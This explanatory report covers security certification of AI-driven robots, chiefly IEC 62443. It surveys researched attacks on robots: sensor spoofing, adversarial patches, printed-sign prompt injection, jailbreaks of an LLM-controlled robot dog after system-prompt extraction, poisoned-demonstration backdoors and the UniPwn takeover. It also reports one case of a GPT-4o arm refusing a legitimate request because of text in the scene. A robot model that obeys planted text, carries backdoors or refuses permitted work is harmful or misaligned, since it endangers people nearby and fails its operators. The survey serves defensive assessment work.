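# Security certification of AI-driven robots and other machines that act on what they sense

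## What does it mean to certify the security of a robot?

A security certificate for a robot is a written statement by an independent body that a named robot, some part of it, or its maker's development process meets a published security standard. Buyers want certificates because most of them cannot examine the product themselves and would rather not take the maker's word for it. The Common Criteria (2022), a general standard for evaluating the security of computer products, give this as the reason for having evaluations. Agencies of twelve governments hold the standard jointly.

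Most security certificates that robot makers hold are based on standards for two older kinds of equipment. One is operational technology (OT), the computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment such as factory machinery. The other is the Internet of Things (IoT), everyday devices with a network connection, such as cameras and robot vacuum cleaners. These standards mainly cover logins, network interfaces, software updates and configuration.

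A classical industrial robot repeats movements that an engineer programmed. Many newer robots use learned models, which are software trained on examples, to interpret camera images, laser scans and spoken instructions and to choose their movements. Somebody who can mislead the model may be able to steer the robot without logging in to it. Whether a certificate covers this kind of attack depends on what the certifying body examined.

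### From sensor signal to movement

The example robot from here on is an imaginary warehouse robot with wheels, an arm, several cameras, a safety laser scanner and a wireless link to a fleet server that assigns jobs. None of these features is unusual. In August 2026, the Taiwanese manufacturer Techman Robot (2026) was promoting robots with built-in visual perception for logistics and factory work under the slogan "See, Think, Act".

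The fleet server sends the robot an instruction to take the blue crate from shelf 14 to the packing table. The cameras turn light into grids of numbers, and the scanner measures distances with reflected laser light. The perception component, which consists of the sensors and the software that turns their signals into a description of the surroundings, must determine where the crate is and whether anyone is in the way. The decision component uses that description and the instruction to choose the next action. Motor controllers convert the action into electric current, and the wheels and joints move. The cameras then record a slightly different scene, and the loop starts again.

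Older robots use separate programs for these steps. The example robot instead uses a vision-language-action model (VLA), a single learned model that takes images and an instruction and outputs movements. Li, Yin and colleagues describe the three parts that modern VLAs share in their survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026). A visual encoder cuts each image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A language backbone, usually adapted from the kind of model behind chatbots, combines those numbers with the words of the instruction. An action decoder then turns the result into robot commands. Some decoders pick movements from a fixed vocabulary, much as a chatbot picks its next word, while others compute continuous values such as joint torques.

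The whole arrangement fits in one expression:

π_θ(a_t | o_≤t, l)

This is the probability that the model outputs action *a* at moment *t*, given all sensor data up to then (*o*) and the instruction (*l*). The subscript θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Many VLAs predict a sequence of future actions from one observation because that makes the movement smoother. As a result, one misleading camera frame can affect several movements before the model processes a new one.

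The safety scanner works separately from all this and feeds a simpler circuit that halts the robot when anything comes within a set distance. Engineers call this automatic stop a safety function, meaning a control function whose failure would raise the risk of injury.

### Three places to attack

Each symbol in the expression above stands for something an attacker could try to change. We can sort these attacks by where the attacker has to be.

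**The network and software.** *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in AI-driven robots, traces an attack of this kind. The programs inside a robot exchange messages over shared middleware. If the middleware does not check who is sending, an attacker's program can join in and publish a false speed command that drives the motors beyond their safe limits. The attack does not involve the model, which may have chosen a good *a* that the attacker replaced before it reached the motors. The usual remedies from OT and IoT security apply: authenticating senders, restricting access and accepting only signed updates.

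**The model and its training data.** Developers train most VLAs by behaviour cloning, which means that the model learns to imitate recorded demonstrations. Training adjusts θ to make this quantity small, averaged over all the recordings:

L(θ) = −Σ_t log π_θ(a_t | o_≤t, l)

The loss falls as the model gives more probability to whatever the demonstrator did, whether or not the demonstrator was honest. A tampered recording therefore changes the weights just as a genuine one does. This makes data poisoning possible, in which someone tampers with training data so that the finished model misbehaves, perhaps only when a particular trigger appears. The supply of recordings is much more open than most industrial supply chains. The Open X-Embodiment collection, which Li and colleagues list among the field's key datasets, pools about a million demonstrations from 21 institutions and 22 types of robot.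 In the poisoning case that Feng and colleagues describe, training on the bad recording gives the model a hidden behaviour, and a trigger scene sets it off much later, far from where the tampering took place. The example robot could pass every acceptance trial and still have such a behaviour if no trial happened to include the trigger.

An attacker can change *o* from outside the machine through **the physical scene**. An adversarial input is an object, image, sound or signal made to cause a learned model to err, such as a printed pattern on a crate. Sensor spoofing means sending false physical signals to a sensor. For example, a laser pulse aimed at a scanner can make the robot detect an obstacle that is not there and brake hard. Prompt injection means placing text or speech where the robot's sensors will pick it up, so that the model treats it as an instruction. VLAs are vulnerable to prompt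 injection because, as Li and colleagues point out, they inherit the weaknesses of the language models inside them. A VLA might then treat the text on a sheet of paper taped to shelf 14 as an instruction that conflicts with the job from the fleet server.

Attacks through the scene a robot senses are hard to certify against because the attacker needs no password, opens no connection and alters no file. Every program on the robot runs as its maker shipped it. An inspector could correctly confirm that the logins, encryption and update mechanism all work, and such an attack could still make the robot drive to the wrong place.

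The three places are only a way to sort attacks, and an attacker can combine them. For example, an attacker can poison a model so that it malfunctions when somebody later carries a trigger into the warehouse.

### Why a robot joins security and safety

Engineers have long distinguished safety, which concerns harm from faults and accidents, from security, which concerns harm that somebody causes on purpose. The policy paper *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) divides the physical risks of AI-driven robots the same way. Its examples of accidents include a humanoid robot that sets a full glass of milk on a tilted table because it failed to predict what would happen. Its examples of deliberate harm include an attacker who talks a robot into bypassing its safeguards and running into people.

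For an office computer, the two subjects can mostly be treated separately. The Common Criteria describe security in terms of information and equipment that somebody could disclose, modify or put out of use, though they leave room for other aspects. A misleading pattern on a crate fits that description badly, because it makes the robot misjudge what is in front of it without disclosing anything, changing stored data or putting the robot out of use.

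In a robot, security and safety failures can have the same outcome. Feng and colleagues note that a hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can produce the same phantom obstacle, and so the same collision. A collision that hurts someone is a safety incident, and it is also a security incident if someone caused it deliberately.

Evidence of safety does not easily carry over to security. A safety engineer may reasonably accept a reflection that causes a scanner error once in ten million hours, because the error occurs at random. An attacker who has learned to produce that reflection can repeat it at will, and can wait until a person is standing behind the robot. A long record of few accidents is therefore weak evidence that the robot can withstand deliberate deception. Safety functions carry over better. A working stop function halts the robot whatever caused the bad movement, and may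 well limit an attack that its designers never considered.

### The vocabulary of certification

A standard here is a published document that sets requirements, and conformity assessment is any procedure for showing that something meets them. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for the field, applies the term to processes, services, data and organisations as well as products. The effort involved ranges from a laboratory test to the maker's own paperwork, so it is useful to ask who did the assessment.

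If the maker assesses the robot's security, the result is a declaration, commonly called a self-declaration. This is also true if a consultant does the assessment on the maker's behalf and under its control. If the assessor is independent of the maker and has no interest in the product as a user, the result is a certificate. A scheme is the set of rules that fix what gets assessed, against which requirements and by what method. A label is a mark on the box or the product for buyers to see. Some labels rest on certificates and others on self-declarations, so buyers learn little from the word "label" alone.

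After issuing a certificate, the certification body can repeat its checks, a practice called surveillance, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the product no longer meets the requirements. This follow-up matters for a robot that receives a new model every few weeks.

EU law also uses the term "harmonised standard". Such a standard begins with a request from the European Commission to one of the three recognised European standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, as the Product Compliance Institute (2022) explains in *New harmonized standards for the LVD Directive*. Once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to the finished standard, a maker who follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities presume the product meets the legal requirements that the standard addresses. The presumption doesn't extend to other requirements, so following a standard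 that deals only with passwords creates no presumption about cameras. More than 3,600 harmonised standards exist, according to a Commission text in the files of the Danish parliament's European affairs committee, the Europaudvalget (2025). Their use is voluntary, as the European Parliament (2025) notes in a resolution on product law, but a maker who shows conformity some other way doesn't get the presumption.

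The most useful term for a sceptical reader is "target of evaluation", the exact set of hardware, software and functions that an assessment examined. The term comes from the Common Criteria, which allow the target to be a whole product, part of one or a set of several. The Common Criteria warn that evaluating a part "should not be misrepresented as the evaluation of the entire IT product". They also state that an evaluation has meaning only for the security properties that the evaluators examined and the methods they used.

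A Common Criteria evaluation does not assess the operational environment, which is everything outside the target. The evaluator assumes that the environment matches its description in the security target, the document that lists the threats, assumptions and requirements for the product. This is sensible for a file server, because someone else can check the lock on the server room. But if the security target for the example robot listed the assumption that only trusted people can place objects in view of the cameras, the evaluator would accept it. Attacks through the scene would then be excluded from the evaluation before any testing began, without anyone having acted improperly.

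### One robot, two certificates and a gap

Suppose the maker of the example robot holds two certificates under IEC 62443, a family of security standards for industrial control systems. One covers the robot's controller, the computer that runs the motors and handles network connections. The other covers the maker's development process. A sales brochure could accurately call this robot "certified to IEC 62443" even though the maker has no certificate for the VLA.

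In July 2026 the German manufacturer KUKA (2026) announced that the combination of its iiQKA.OS2 operating system and KR C5 controller had been certified under IEC 62443-4-2, the part of the IEC 62443 family that covers individual components. The certificate is for Security Level 2, on a scale from 1 to 4 for the strength of attacker that a product should withstand. The announcement mentions controlled access and secure communication but no assessment of an AI model. Phoenix Contact, which makes industrial electronics, has separate certificates for its development process and its products. The testing company TÜV Rheinland recertified the process under IEC 62443-4-1 in early 2025, and more than ten individual products have their own certificates under part 4-2.

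Techman Robot followed in October 2026 with a Security Level 2 certificate for its TM AI Cobot S Series, in a release about "trusted Physical AI deployment". The target of evaluation determines whether the certificate is even partly about the AI. A buyer could easily assume that it is, but the name of the standard and the level don't show this.

Certificates can be much narrower than these. In December 2023 the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA (2023) certified a KUKA mobile robot, the KMR iisy CR, only for its electrostatic charge. The certificate applies to the named product in its original state and is valid for five years. Nobody is likely to read it as a judgement on the robot's cybersecurity. It is easier to misread what a security certificate covers, because the part the assessor examined and the part the buyer worries about are both called "security".

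The controller certificate is still worth having, and it also helps protect the model. A controller that rejects unsigned updates makes it harder for an intruder to replace the model's weights. But this check only keeps the weights as the maker delivered them, including any hidden behaviour they acquired in training.

One difficulty with certifying the model as well is finding a standard to certify it against. *ARC* (2026) reviews the ISO standards for robots and several projects at the engineering association IEEE. It finds that the ISO standards cover physical behaviour, such as collision forces and emergency stops, but not whether a robot can handle an ambiguous instruction or recognise when it should decline to act. According to the paper, none of the IEEE projects yet yields a certifiable assessment of such abilities in deployed robots. These findings call for some caution, because the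 paper is proposing its own scheme and sets a high bar that includes cryptographic proof of each result.

### When does a scheme cover an attack?

It is easy to find a phrase in almost any security standard that could, read generously, apply to almost any attack. A stricter test consists of four questions, put to one scheme and one attack at a time:

1. Does the scheme name the attack?
2. Does it require a defence?
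3. Does it require a test with a pass mark?
4. Does an outside body check the result?

A robot might obey instructions on a sheet of paper, like the one taped to shelf 14, which is a form of prompt injection. A certification scheme might mention prompt injection only in an appendix of things to think about, and ask nothing further of the maker. It might require "appropriate measures" and leave the maker to decide what is appropriate, or require a trial without setting a threshold. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, testing only means determining some characteristic by a set procedure, so a laboratory could test the robot correctly and report that it obeyed the paper in 30 trials out of 100. A pass mark determines whether the result is good enough, for example by requiring the robot to keep to its assigned job in 99 trials out of 100, with sheets the maker has not seen beforehand. (These figures are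 invented.) If the maker runs the trial and reports the result itself, the buyer still has to take the maker's word.

A scheme should name the attack because laboratories can interpret a general requirement differently. A duty to protect the robot against manipulated inputs arguably covers the sheet of paper, but one laboratory might read it that way while another took "inputs" to mean network messages, and both would issue the same certificate. The scheme need not use the term "prompt injection", as long as its wording leaves two competent assessors in no doubt that they have to check for the attack.

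Many schemes that fall short on one or more of the four questions still make robots harder to attack. Answering yes to all four would not prove that the required test is a good one, because how much a pass reveals depends on which attacks the laboratory tries.

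## How can a robot be attacked through what it senses and how it decides?

Attacks on a robot's perception and decision components need different kinds of access. Some need only a spot within sight of the robot, and others need a chance to speak to it. An attacker who tampers with training recordings might do so from another continent.

Published attack success rates need careful reading, because "success" can mean making a robot fail at its task or making it carry out a different task that the attacker chose. Causing a failure is fairly easy, since robots with learned models often fail without being attacked, but making the robot carry out the attacker's task is much harder. Many of the rates also come from simulators or still photographs. The most common simulator is LIBERO, a collection of tabletop tasks for a virtual robot arm.

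### False signals sent to a sensor

Many mobile robots work out where they are by lining up each new scan from a laser scanner, or lidar, with earlier ones. An attacker who fires laser pulses at the scanner can make false walls appear in the scan. If the software uses those walls to line up the scans, the robot loses track of its position.

*SLAMSpoof* (2025) tested this on a ground vehicle with a 32-layer scanner, using a spoofing device that can follow a moving target from up to 50 metres away. The vehicle's estimate of its position was off by several metres, even though the device falsified only 8 to 10 of the 32 layers.

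Early attacks of this kind worked mainly in bare surroundings, because in cluttered places the many real walls and corners keep the alignment accurate. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) extended the attacks to cluttered places by making the false walls move. The attacker has to know the robot's route and type of scanner but has no access to its software. In simulation, with the device at 100 points along each of three courses, the attack shifted the position estimate by at least 3 metres in 87.2 percent of trials, compared with 22.8 percent for the older method.

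On real hardware, indoors, the rate came close to 100 percent for all three positioning programs. The researchers recorded data from a sensor rig under attack and then ran the positioning software 100 times on each recording, with different random starting values. The result is therefore weaker evidence than 100 separate attacks on a moving robot would be.

Nagata and colleagues also expect the attack to work less well against newer scanners, which vary the timing of their pulses. Their defence compares the laser-based position with the motion sensors' readings and switches to the motion sensors when the two disagree. In simulation, it caught 97 percent of the errors caused by spoofing, and 96 percent of its alarms were genuine. All of this concerns scanners that a robot uses to navigate, and the example robot's safety scanner is a separate device.

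Sound can make the gyroscopes in drones and robots report a rotation that never happened. These motion sensors contain a tiny vibrating mass, which sound at the right pitch can shake. In *Banshee*, Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026) used this attack against a commercial drone that films and follows a chosen person. The drone's camera sits on a gimbal, a motorised mount that keeps the picture steady. When the gimbal corrects for the false rotation, the picture drifts, and the tracking software may lock on to somebody else.

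*Banshee* reports a headline success rate of 95.5 percent, but this includes bench tests and counts a lost target as a success. In flight, the drone switched to the wrong person in 6 of 10 trials and either switched or lost its target in 8 of 10. The sound source was fixed to the drone, so a real attacker would first have needed to get hold of the drone. A loudspeaker that did not touch the drone worked about as well on the bench, but the researchers did not try it in flight. In simulation, the drone switched targets in 75.0 percent of trials and either switched or lost its target in 93.6 percent.

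Reviewers disagree about how far such results apply to other machines. *SoK: Cybersecurity Assessment of Humanoid Ecosystem* (2025) treats attacks on a type of sensor as relevant to any robot that uses it. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that deployed vehicles combine several sensors, which weakens the effect of attacks that use sound. Both can be right, because a warehouse robot's gyroscope may be as easy to shake as a drone's, but its readings would conflict with those from the robot's wheel sensors and cameras.

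Outdoor robots also depend on satellite navigation. The signals are faint by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can overpower them with false ones. Feng and colleagues list this among the attacks that can corrupt a robot's position estimate and lead to unsafe navigation. The example robot works indoors and doesn't use satellite signals.

### Patterns placed in the scene

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that a computer has adjusted until it disrupts a particular model. The attacker needs somewhere to put the patch and usually some access to the model beforehand.

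In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) placed a printed patch 18 centimetres square in front of the camera of a ROKAE robot arm. The arm ran OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model that anyone can download. Without the patch, the arm put a bottle into a pot in 72 percent of 50 trials; with the patch, the success rate was 12 percent. On a second task, moving a toy tiger between bowls, success fell from 58 to 8 percent. The attacker could query the model and read some of its internal signals but could not alter it or send commands to the robot. In simulation, the robot failed 81 percent of the time with the patch, and blurring or compressing the camera images lowered this only to about 80 percent.

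Any unfamiliar object can disrupt a vision-language-action model (VLA), so tests of adversarial patches need a harmless patch for comparison. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) includes one. In its LIBERO tests, OpenVLA failed 23.5 percent of the time with no patch and 39.5 percent with a harmless patch in view. It failed every time with a patch tuned using full access to the model, and in 79 to 86 percent of runs when attackers lacked that access. The paper also shows a real Franka arm freezing when the patch appears and resuming when someone removes it, but reports no success rate for this demonstration.

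An attacker often doesn't need access to the target model, because a patch tuned on one model may work on another. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tuned a patch on a robot model called FastWAM and tried it on another, LaWAM, whose internals they had not used. Over 400 simulated runs, the patch reduced LaWAM's success rate from 99 percent to about 42 percent, while a random pattern of the same kind reduced it to about 92 percent. The patch existed only in the simulator in these runs, although the paper's subtitle includes the word "physical".

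All these patches make a robot fail. Making it do a different task is harder. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) reports trials on a real SO-101 arm that was instructed to pick up a toy bee. With a printed patch on the wall, the arm picked up a watch instead in 8 of 15 trials, compared with 4 of 15 for an earlier method. These trials show that a printed patch can change which object a real robot picks up without any change to its instruction. With so few trials, however, the new patch's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between 30 and 75 percent, and the comparison with the earlier method is not conclusive.

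### Printed words

An adversarial patch looks like coloured noise, which a passer-by might find odd, but printed words used to attack a robot can pass for an ordinary sign.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, placed a second vehicle directly in front of a robotic vehicle, so the correct decision was to stop. OpenAI's model GPT-4o wrongly chose to drive on in about 4 percent of cases without a sign, 88 percent with a printed sign on the second vehicle, and 92.5 percent with the sign off to one side. For the open model InternVL, the rates in the same three conditions were 17, 54 and 42 percent. The attacker could not see inside either model but knew the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The researchers calculated these rates from photographs taken from the robot's position, so the rates measure decisions, not collisions.

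In one explanation, GPT-4o wrote that the vehicle might hit something if it moved forward, but it chose to move forward anyway because the sign suggested that this was safe. The model had interpreted the scene correctly but gave the sign more weight than the obstacle.

*CHAI* also includes a simulated drone that has to make an emergency landing on one of two roofs, one clear and one covered in debris. Without a sign, the drone always chose the clear roof. With a sign on the debris-covered roof, it landed there in 92 percent of runs. Plain handmade signs failed against a driving system in the same study, but the researchers used a computer search to find versions that succeeded.

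Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tested unoptimised notes in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*. They photographed a table with fruit, vegetables and coloured baskets, added one of 20 printed notes, and asked three models what a robot arm should do next. Some notes looked like labels, while others were worded as if they came from an operator or a safety system. The attacker got the intended outcome in 27.0 percent of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4 percent with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0 percent with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B.

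The study's 5,670 trials were ten repeats each of 567 combinations built from 63 photographs, and the arm never moved. The models tested are also well behind the leading ones of late 2026, so the exact rates are probably out of date. Attacks almost never worked unless the model mentioned the note in its explanation, yet models often mentioned a note and carried on with their job. A model can therefore resist an attack either by overlooking the note or by reading it and not following it, but only the second is much use in a robot that has to read.

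Samarakoon and colleagues found that three simple defences substantially cut the attacks' success rate: telling the model to ignore text in the scene, asking it to check its plan against the original order, and masking the text before the picture reaches the model. But robots often need to read. The example robot cannot find shelf 14 if its software masks the shelf numbers.

Two trials in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) show that a robot can err by ignoring relevant text in its surroundings or by acting on irrelevant text. In one, a robot arm controlled by GPT-4o was told to put a toy rabbit in a box and ignored a handwritten warning that the paint was still wet. In the other, it raised a safety alert and refused a legitimate request when a nearby artwork contained the words "stop look around". These are single cases without a success rate, but they show why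 a blanket rule to obey or ignore such text is inadequate.

### Spoken and typed instructions

Anyone who can talk to a robot controlled by a language model can ask it to do harm. The model may refuse. A jailbreak is a way of phrasing the request that gets around the refusal.

Researchers began testing jailbreaks on robots in earnest in 2024. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey of the field, names *BadRobot* as one of the first systematic studies. *BadRobot* found that ordinary jailbreaks, which can get a chatbot to write something dangerous, often fail to make a robot take any physical action.

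RoboPAIR, the method in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), has one language model propose requests and revise them repeatedly. One of its targets was the Unitree Go2, a commercially available robot dog. The researchers extracted the Go2's system prompt, searched for effective phrasings offline, and then spoke them into the robot's phone app. The Go2 generally refused direct requests to enter a forbidden zone, but even simple jailbreaks often got it to go in. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* reports that RoboPAIR and similar methods have high success rates but need a lot of computation and considerable access to the target model.

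An attacker can also give the robot typed instructions. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* assumes that the attacker is the robot's user, whereas *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) considers an attacker who has gained access to the task queue and can add hostile text to a genuine job. For the example robot, that attacker would have to break into the fleet server, which is a conventional intrusion. The same paper also studies text in the robots' surroundings, but the researchers added that text directly to the robots' written observations, so the experiment tested the language model and not whether a camera could have read the text.

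### Poisoned recordings and replaced weights

Data poisoning requires access to the supply of training demonstrations, perhaps months before the customer receives the robot. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off.

*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor in π0.5, a vision-language-action model (VLA), tested on a small AgileX arm. The backdoor was meant to make the arm put a blue cup on a white plate whenever the cup was on the table, whatever instruction the arm had received. For each of four tasks, the researchers added 2 poisoned demonstrations to 200 clean ones. With the cup present, the arm completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials and failed at the instructed task in 72 of 80. Without the cup, it completed the instructed task in 48 of 80 trials, compared with 50 of 80 for a model trained only on clean demonstrations.

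Two recordings in 202 is a small share, but the attacker in this experiment also ran the training, which someone who only adds recordings to a shared collection cannot do. The simulated tests include an older method that is closer to that situation, because it trains on honest and poisoned recordings together in the ordinary way. With 1 percent of the recordings poisoned, the older method made the robot do the attacker's task in 8 to 17 percent of runs, depending on the model, compared with 75 to 80 percent for the new method. But when the trigger was present, the older method made the robot fail its own task in 73 to 94 percent of runs, so an attacker who only wants the robot to fail may not need to control the training.

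Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor. Huang and colleagues trained one poisoned model for another 5,000 steps on clean demonstrations, and the attack kept 85 percent of its original success rate.

*AttackVLA* (2025) reports a second set of physical results, from 200 trials on a Franka arm. One backdoor worked in 20 percent of trials and another in 50 percent. One version of the second backdoor made the arm pick up fried chicken and drop it in the rubbish. An adversarial attack that needed no poisoned training worked in 42.5 percent. All three attacks worked less often than in simulation, which is a reason to discount simulated success rates in general, though not to dismiss them.

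*Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a robot that keeps learning could store the result of a triggered attack as normal experience and later train on it. The paper also warns about world models, which are learned models that predict what will happen next. Developers can use them to generate artificial training data, so one poisoned world model could produce many poisoned recordings.

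An attacker who can replace the finished weights doesn't need to influence anyone else's training. The blue cup experiment is closer to this case, since the attacker produced the whole adapted model. A robot maker runs the same risk if it downloads an adapted model from a stranger, and signing the model afterwards does not help.

### UniPwn: a takeover through the Bluetooth setup

In September 2025, an attacker could take over a Unitree robot without using any of these techniques. The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre discovered a flaw, known as UniPwn, in the Bluetooth interface that owners use to connect their robots to Wi-Fi. Anyone within Bluetooth range could gain root access, which means complete control of the robot's computer. The flaw affected two four-legged models, the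 Go2 and B2, and two humanoids, the G1 and H1. An infected robot could also look for other Unitree robots nearby and infect them without human help.

*CVE-2025-35027*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software flaws, classes this as command injection, in which a program mistakenly runs outside text as a command. Prompt injection exploits a similar confusion but is much harder to prevent. A programmer can stop command injection by checking the text before the program uses it, but a model has to interpret a sign to detect any instruction in it, and by then the instruction may already have taken effect.

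The researchers who discovered the UniPwn flaws said Unitree showed "no meaningful engagement" when they contacted it, according to PC Gamer's *Horrible news* (2025). *Researchers Expose UniPwn Flaws Letting Hackers Seize Unitree Robots and Spread Infections*, from the news aggregator Particle News, reports that Unitree acknowledged the problem on 29 September 2025 and promised updates.

The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a researcher disclosed two further ways to take full control of the G1 EDU humanoid, one of them again starting from Bluetooth. In July, Unitree had already fixed a related weakness in its cloud service, which had not properly checked which account owned which robot and so opened a route to other people's G1s. When the researcher went public, nobody could confirm a firmware version that fixed the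 remaining flaws.

An intruder who reaches a robot's internal network can also attack its middleware, which is often the Robot Operating System (ROS). Samarakoon and colleagues cite earlier studies in which unauthorised programs inserted messages into a ROS system and impersonated or blocked other programs. The newer ROS 2 usually sends messages through DDS (Data Distribution Service), an industrial messaging standard. DDS has security extensions that authenticate programs and encrypt their messages, but the robot's developer has to switch them on.

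Weak middleware also makes attacks on perception easier. An intruder who can insert messages could send the model a false camera image without having to print a patch or account for the lighting.

### Which route will attackers take?

Attackers are arguably more likely to use stolen passwords, cloud services and update channels than to manipulate what a robot senses. A flaw like UniPwn works on every unrepaired robot of the affected models. Cloud and update attacks need nobody on site and can reach a whole fleet at once. They also leave the attacker in control, whereas a printed sign influences one robot only while it can see the sign. Far more criminals know how to steal a password than how to tune an adversarial patch.

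Several of the experiments on perception support this view indirectly, because the attacker needed conventional access first, and anyone with that much access might find it simpler to take over the machine. The drone in *Banshee* carried the attacker's hardware. The search for Go2 jailbreaks used a system prompt that the researchers had extracted from the robot. The blue-cup backdoor required control of training.

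The argument is weaker for printed text. A note costs almost nothing, leaves no trace in a login record and needs little skill. Unoptimised notes succeed 27 to 29 percent of the time, which would be poor for someone trying to hijack a fleet but good enough for a prankster or a disgruntled employee who can keep trying. Access to the model is also becoming less of a barrier, because many developers build on VLAs that anyone can download, and some patches also work on models they weren't designed for. If makers close the conventional routes, attackers will have more reason to attack through the scene.

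Real incidents are few, and most used conventional routes. Intruders have taken over robot vacuum cleaners in people's homes through accounts and network connections. For UniPwn, the advisory on *CVE-2025-35027* lists a proof of concept but no actual attacks. Researchers carried out all the patch, sign, jailbreak and backdoor attacks described above. Satellite navigation is an exception, because armed forces transmit false signals against drones in war zones.

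The lack of reported attacks through cameras and microphones is weaker evidence of their rarity than it seems, because such attacks can look like ordinary mistakes. An intrusion into a robot's software may leave log entries or altered files for an investigator to find. But if an attacker puts up a sign that a robot misreads, and the robot drops a crate, it appears to have made a common error. Few operators would think to look for a sign, and the attacker can remove it afterward.

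The example robot could be attacked through the scene even though its warehouse is closed to the public, because it handles crates that come from outside. Somebody could put a printed pattern or a line of text in front of its cameras by sticking it on a parcel and having the parcel delivered.

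## What does the industrial security standard IEC 62443 test in a robot?

KUKA and Techman obtained their 2026 certificates under the IEC 62443 family of standards. Three of its parts matter most for a robot. Part 4-1 sets out how a maker should develop and maintain secure products. Part 4-2 lists the security capabilities that an individual component, such as a controller, must have. Part 3-3 does the same for a complete system, such as the example robot and its fleet server. A supplement, IEC PAS 62443-1-6, covers applying the series to the industrial Internet of Things.

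For a product certificate, Part 4-2 determines whether the evaluation covers cameras and learned models at all. The current edition dates from 2019. CENELEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2026) is a draft amendment that would let makers use the standard to comply with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. For each requirement, the draft adds a rule on when it applies and a criterion for passing, and it describes 22 tests. National committees had until 5 June 2026 to respond. The catalogue entry for IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2019) lists August 2027 as the amendment's publication date, and the text could change before then. Current certificates are based on the 2019 edition, but the draft describes in more detail what an evaluator should look for.

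### Seven subjects and four levels

Part 4-2 groups its requirements under seven headings, which it calls foundational requirements:

- **Identification and authentication control:** who or what can connect to the component.
- **Use control:** what each user may do once connected.
- **System integrity:** protection against tampering.
- **Data confidentiality:** protection against eavesdropping and data theft.
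- **Restricted data flow:** separation between networks.
- **Timely response to events:** logs and alerts when something happens.
- **Resource availability:** the ability to keep working under attack.

If IEC 62443 covers attacks on perception, they fall under system integrity. CENELEC counts sensors and actuators as operational technology, along with controllers, so the standard can apply to a robot's camera.

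Under each heading, a component can reach one of four security levels. Each higher level corresponds to a stronger attacker, and some requirements become stricter from one level to the next. The table shows how the draft treats three of these requirements.

| Level | Attacker | Logging in | Installing updates | Checking input data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse | Users identify themselves, possibly with a shared account | The component can install updates | The component withstands invalid input |
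| 2 | Simple means, low resources, generic skills, low motivation | Each user has a unique identity | The component first verifies the update's origin and integrity | Same as Level 1 |
| 3 | Sophisticated means, moderate resources, industrial control skills, moderate motivation | Each user needs two or more proofs of identity | Same as Level 2 | Same as Level 1 |
| 4 | Sophisticated means, extended resources, industrial control skills, high motivation | Same as Level 3 | Same as Level 2 | Same as Level 1 |

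The last column matters most for a robot that acts on what it sees. Higher levels require stronger logins, but the criterion for input data is the same from Level 1 to Level 4.

A component can have a different level under each of the seven headings, so a buyer who sees a single number should ask whether it applies to all of them. The levels in Part 4-2 describe only what a component is capable of, which IEC distinguishes from the level an installed system actually achieves. For example, a robot with a Level 2 certificate may be running in a warehouse where someone has switched off some of its protections.

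### Who issues the certificates?

The IEC publishes the standard, and other organisations assess products against it. Rockwell Automation (2025) announced that TÜV Rheinland had certified two families of motor drives to Part 4-2 at Level 1. UL Solutions certified EtherCAT, a network protocol for industrial machines, at Level 2, according to IEN Europe's *UL Solutions Certifies EtherCAT's Cyber Resilience* (2026). Automation World's *ISASecure Launches HCSA Certification Scheme For High-Criticality Industrial Components* (2026) reports that the newest scheme from ISASecure, a certification programme built around the same standards, helps makers get their products onto a US list for national security systems.

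Some certificates cover a company's development process rather than a product, and the two kinds are easy to confuse. TÜV Rheinland certified the development process at a Mitsubishi Electric works in Japan under Part 4-1 at "Maturity Level 2", which describes how well the company manages its process and is on a different scale from the security levels. The download page for Universal Robots' *Cyber Security Management Certificate* (2026) lists robots from the UR3e to the UR20, but the certificate covers the development process of the company's parent organisation, Teradyne Robotics, and not any of those robots.

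The UR3e has also been assessed without receiving a certificate. Alias Robotics, which sells robot security products, had its AI tool check the arm against the Level 1 requirements of Part 4-2 and generate a report. Such a report may be useful to an owner, but an automated check by a security vendor doesn't have the standing of a certification body's decision.

Some certificates disclose more than others. IECEE, a certification system run by the IEC, issued a *Certificate of Conformity* (2023) to a Taiwanese university under Part 3-3. The certificate has a field for three numbers: requirements passed, requirements judged not applicable, and the total. A maker may argue that a requirement doesn't apply to its product, so two products can have the same security level even though their evaluators checked different requirements. Under CENELEC's draft, the maker records these decisions in a "statement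 of applicability", and the evaluator examines the reason for each exclusion.

Much of the evaluator's work under the draft is reviewing the maker's own test results. For each requirement, the evaluator decides whether the tests were suitable and the results correct. An outside body therefore checks the evidence, but it does not have to attack the robot itself.

### The KUKA and Techman certificates

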